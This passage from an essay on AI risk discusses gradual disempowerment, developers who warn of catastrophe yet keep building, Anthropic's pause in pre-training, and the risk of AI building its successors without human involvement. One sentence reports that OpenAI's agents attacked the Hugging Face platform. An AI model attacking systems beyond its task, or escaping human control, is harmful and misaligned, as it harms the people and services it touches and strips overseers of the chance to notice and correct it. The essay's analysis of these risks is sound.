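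The comparison depends on who gains. The power that dukes lost went to people who could enjoy better lives. If AI systems feel nothing, the universe could fill up with successful companies without anyone being better off. If they have lives that can go well, Barnett has a serious moral argument that does not depend on shame. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts that succession need not mean doom, but he thinks a good outcome would be extremely hard to achieve, especially if people lost control without intending to.

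### Developers who warn and keep building

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. According to Prospect, he warned that many of the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within a decade. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, quickly agreed with him. Both companies have continued to build more capable AI.

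Anders would probably have recognised these developers, who seem to know about a possible catastrophe the way the military planner knew how many people his bomb would kill, and then go back to work. They are also a good test of his idea, because nobody can say they lack information.

Competition is a simpler explanation. Suppose the head of a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if she leaves AI to her rivals, 9 per cent if she stays in the race and makes her own systems safer, and 2 per cent if everyone slows down. If she can't make the others slow down, staying in the race is the safest thing she can do. She can fully understand the danger, fear it, and still keep building AI. She should also ask the government to slow everyone down.

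Amodei has done roughly that. On 30 November 2026 he published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no safety incident prompted the delay.

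Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But it has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it has not made enough progress by January.

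Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to help build more capable ones. Amodei compares this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Yet he recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, which attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. This is the best evidence that competition matters. If Amodei simply could not imagine the danger, he would have no reason to recommend a much longer wait than he is willing to impose on his own company.

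During the waiting period, "without us" also applies to the people who build AI. UNN reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Amodei says models can't yet create their successors without human involvement, but may soon be able to. If that happens, the developers would also lose their part in the work, and with it one of their chances to notice that something had gone wrong.

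OpenAI also says that caution has put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most powerful models in September to work on safety. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which people could raise as safety methods improved. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it.

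Outsiders have reason to be suspicious of all this. In a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of stirring up fear to get rules that would hold back its competitors. The journalist Reed Albergotti points out that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so slowing down could help the companies' finances. Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public on 19 November, rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though a broker also recommended them that day and Anthropic joined a major stock index. If investors don't mind a delay, competition is a weaker excuse for not extending it.

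Amodei thinks only a law can make everyone comply. He wants companies to assess the risks before they train or use a model, and outside inspectors to work inside the companies. He would also let regulators ban dangerous releases and limit how fast AI can improve itself. An agreement among the companies might be illegal, since competition law forbids rivals to agree to produce less. OpenAI has asked members of Congress about this. According to UA.News, OpenAI has not said what should happen to companies that break its proposed limit. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that train these models, does not think the industry needs to slow down.

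Competition therefore explains much of what the developers do, but the Promethean gap may explain some of the rest. The imaginary head of a company stayed in the race because she thought this lowered the risk from 10 per cent to 9. Both figures are guesses, and someone whose career depends on the second being lower is likely to guess that it is. For eight billion people, one percentage point is equivalent to 80 million deaths. If she felt even a small part of this, she might ask a few people outside the company to check her figures, including someone who wants the company to close.

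OpenAI paused its strongest models only after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This suggests that an actual incident moved people more than years of warnings had, as Anders would have expected. But Anthropic, if Amodei is right, delayed its next model because of a danger that nobody had yet seen. Even if six weeks is far too short a delay, anyone who acts on an unseen danger has grasped at least some of it.

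### A cure on the other side

Prospect argues that the problem may be a conflict between two kinds of imagination rather than a lack of it. In one, the present world is limited and full of suffering, and what follows could be magnificent. The investor Marc Andreessen writes in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The other comes from the catastrophes of the twentieth century and makes people suspicious of any future so splendid that those alive now begin to look expendable. Prospect connects it with Hannah Arendt's writing on how totalitarian governments made human beings superfluous.

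This explains Andreessen's moral confidence about building AI, which competition does not explain. A company director who fears her rivals might build AI reluctantly, but Andreessen thinks that building it is courageous. Prospect concedes that money and rivalry between countries matter, but argues that they can't fully account for this confidence.

Prospect's account also complicates Anders's view that believers in progress are blind to the end of the world. The enthusiasts it describes talk about vast upheaval, but they already picture a better world after it. Anders's advice to widen the imagination would not help much, because they could reply that they have widened theirs further than he did.

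Even so, the benefits of AI are easier to imagine than the danger. People can easily picture a child who recovers from leukaemia because of a new drug, and AI may well help to discover one. Prospect observes that nuclear war has the image of the mushroom cloud, whereas the loss of control over a superintelligence can be described only in probabilities and technical language. To that extent, the clash between the two imaginations is also an example of the Promethean gap.

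Prospect's argument fits Andreessen better than it fits Amodei, who warns of the danger and asks for limits. Developers' responses to a law that bound every company would help show their motives. Those who keep going only because of their rivals should welcome it and slow down, while those who believe that each month of delay means more deaths should oppose it. A developer who knows the danger only in the way the planner knew his estimate might also support the law, but then treat each safety test as routine paperwork.
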